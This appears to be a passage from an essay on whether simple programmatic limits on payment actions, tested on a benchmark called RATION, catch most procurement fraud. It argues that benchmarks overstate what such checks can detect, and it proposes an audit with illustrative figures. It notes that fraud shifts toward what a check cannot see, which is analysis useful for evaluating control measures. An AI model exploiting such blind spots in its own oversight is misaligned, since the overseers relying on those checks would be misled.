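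Optimists reply that a policy doesn't have to express everything. The frauds that worry a finance manager most are fake suppliers, changed bank details and duplicate payments, and all of these leave traces in the records. If they cause most of the losses, the company can accept buying an occasional unnecessary box of paper.

The tests of RATION offer some support, since simple limits on single actions stopped most of the attacks it prevented. But benchmark designers need a definite way to score whether an attack succeeded, so they tend to choose harms that a program can recognize. Such benchmarks are likely to overstate the share of harms that a program can check for.

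A company could test the optimists' claim on its own losses. It would fix the policy first, then collect every bad payment from the past three years. Two reviewers who hadn't written the policy would separately decide whether the records available on the day would have been enough to stop each payment. They should add up the money as well as the cases, because the answers can differ (figures illustrative):

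| | Cases | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program could have stopped it | 80 | $5,000 | $400,000 |
| The records weren't enough | 20 | $30,000 | $600,000 |

Here a program could have stopped 80% of the bad payments but only 40% of the losses.

Past cases also include only the problems somebody noticed. A supplier complains when it isn't paid, but nobody complains about goods sitting unused in a storeroom. The company should also take a random sample of paid invoices, say 500, and send someone to look at the goods and talk to the people who ordered them. If that person finds no unnecessary purchases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 invoices in a year with 10,000. The company could run the policy on the same 500 invoices to see how many good ones it would refuse.

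The company would need to repeat the exercise after the policy had run for a year, because dishonest people may move to whatever the policy can't check. If losses to fake suppliers fell by $300,000 but spending on unneeded goods rose by $200,000, the policy would have saved only $100,000.
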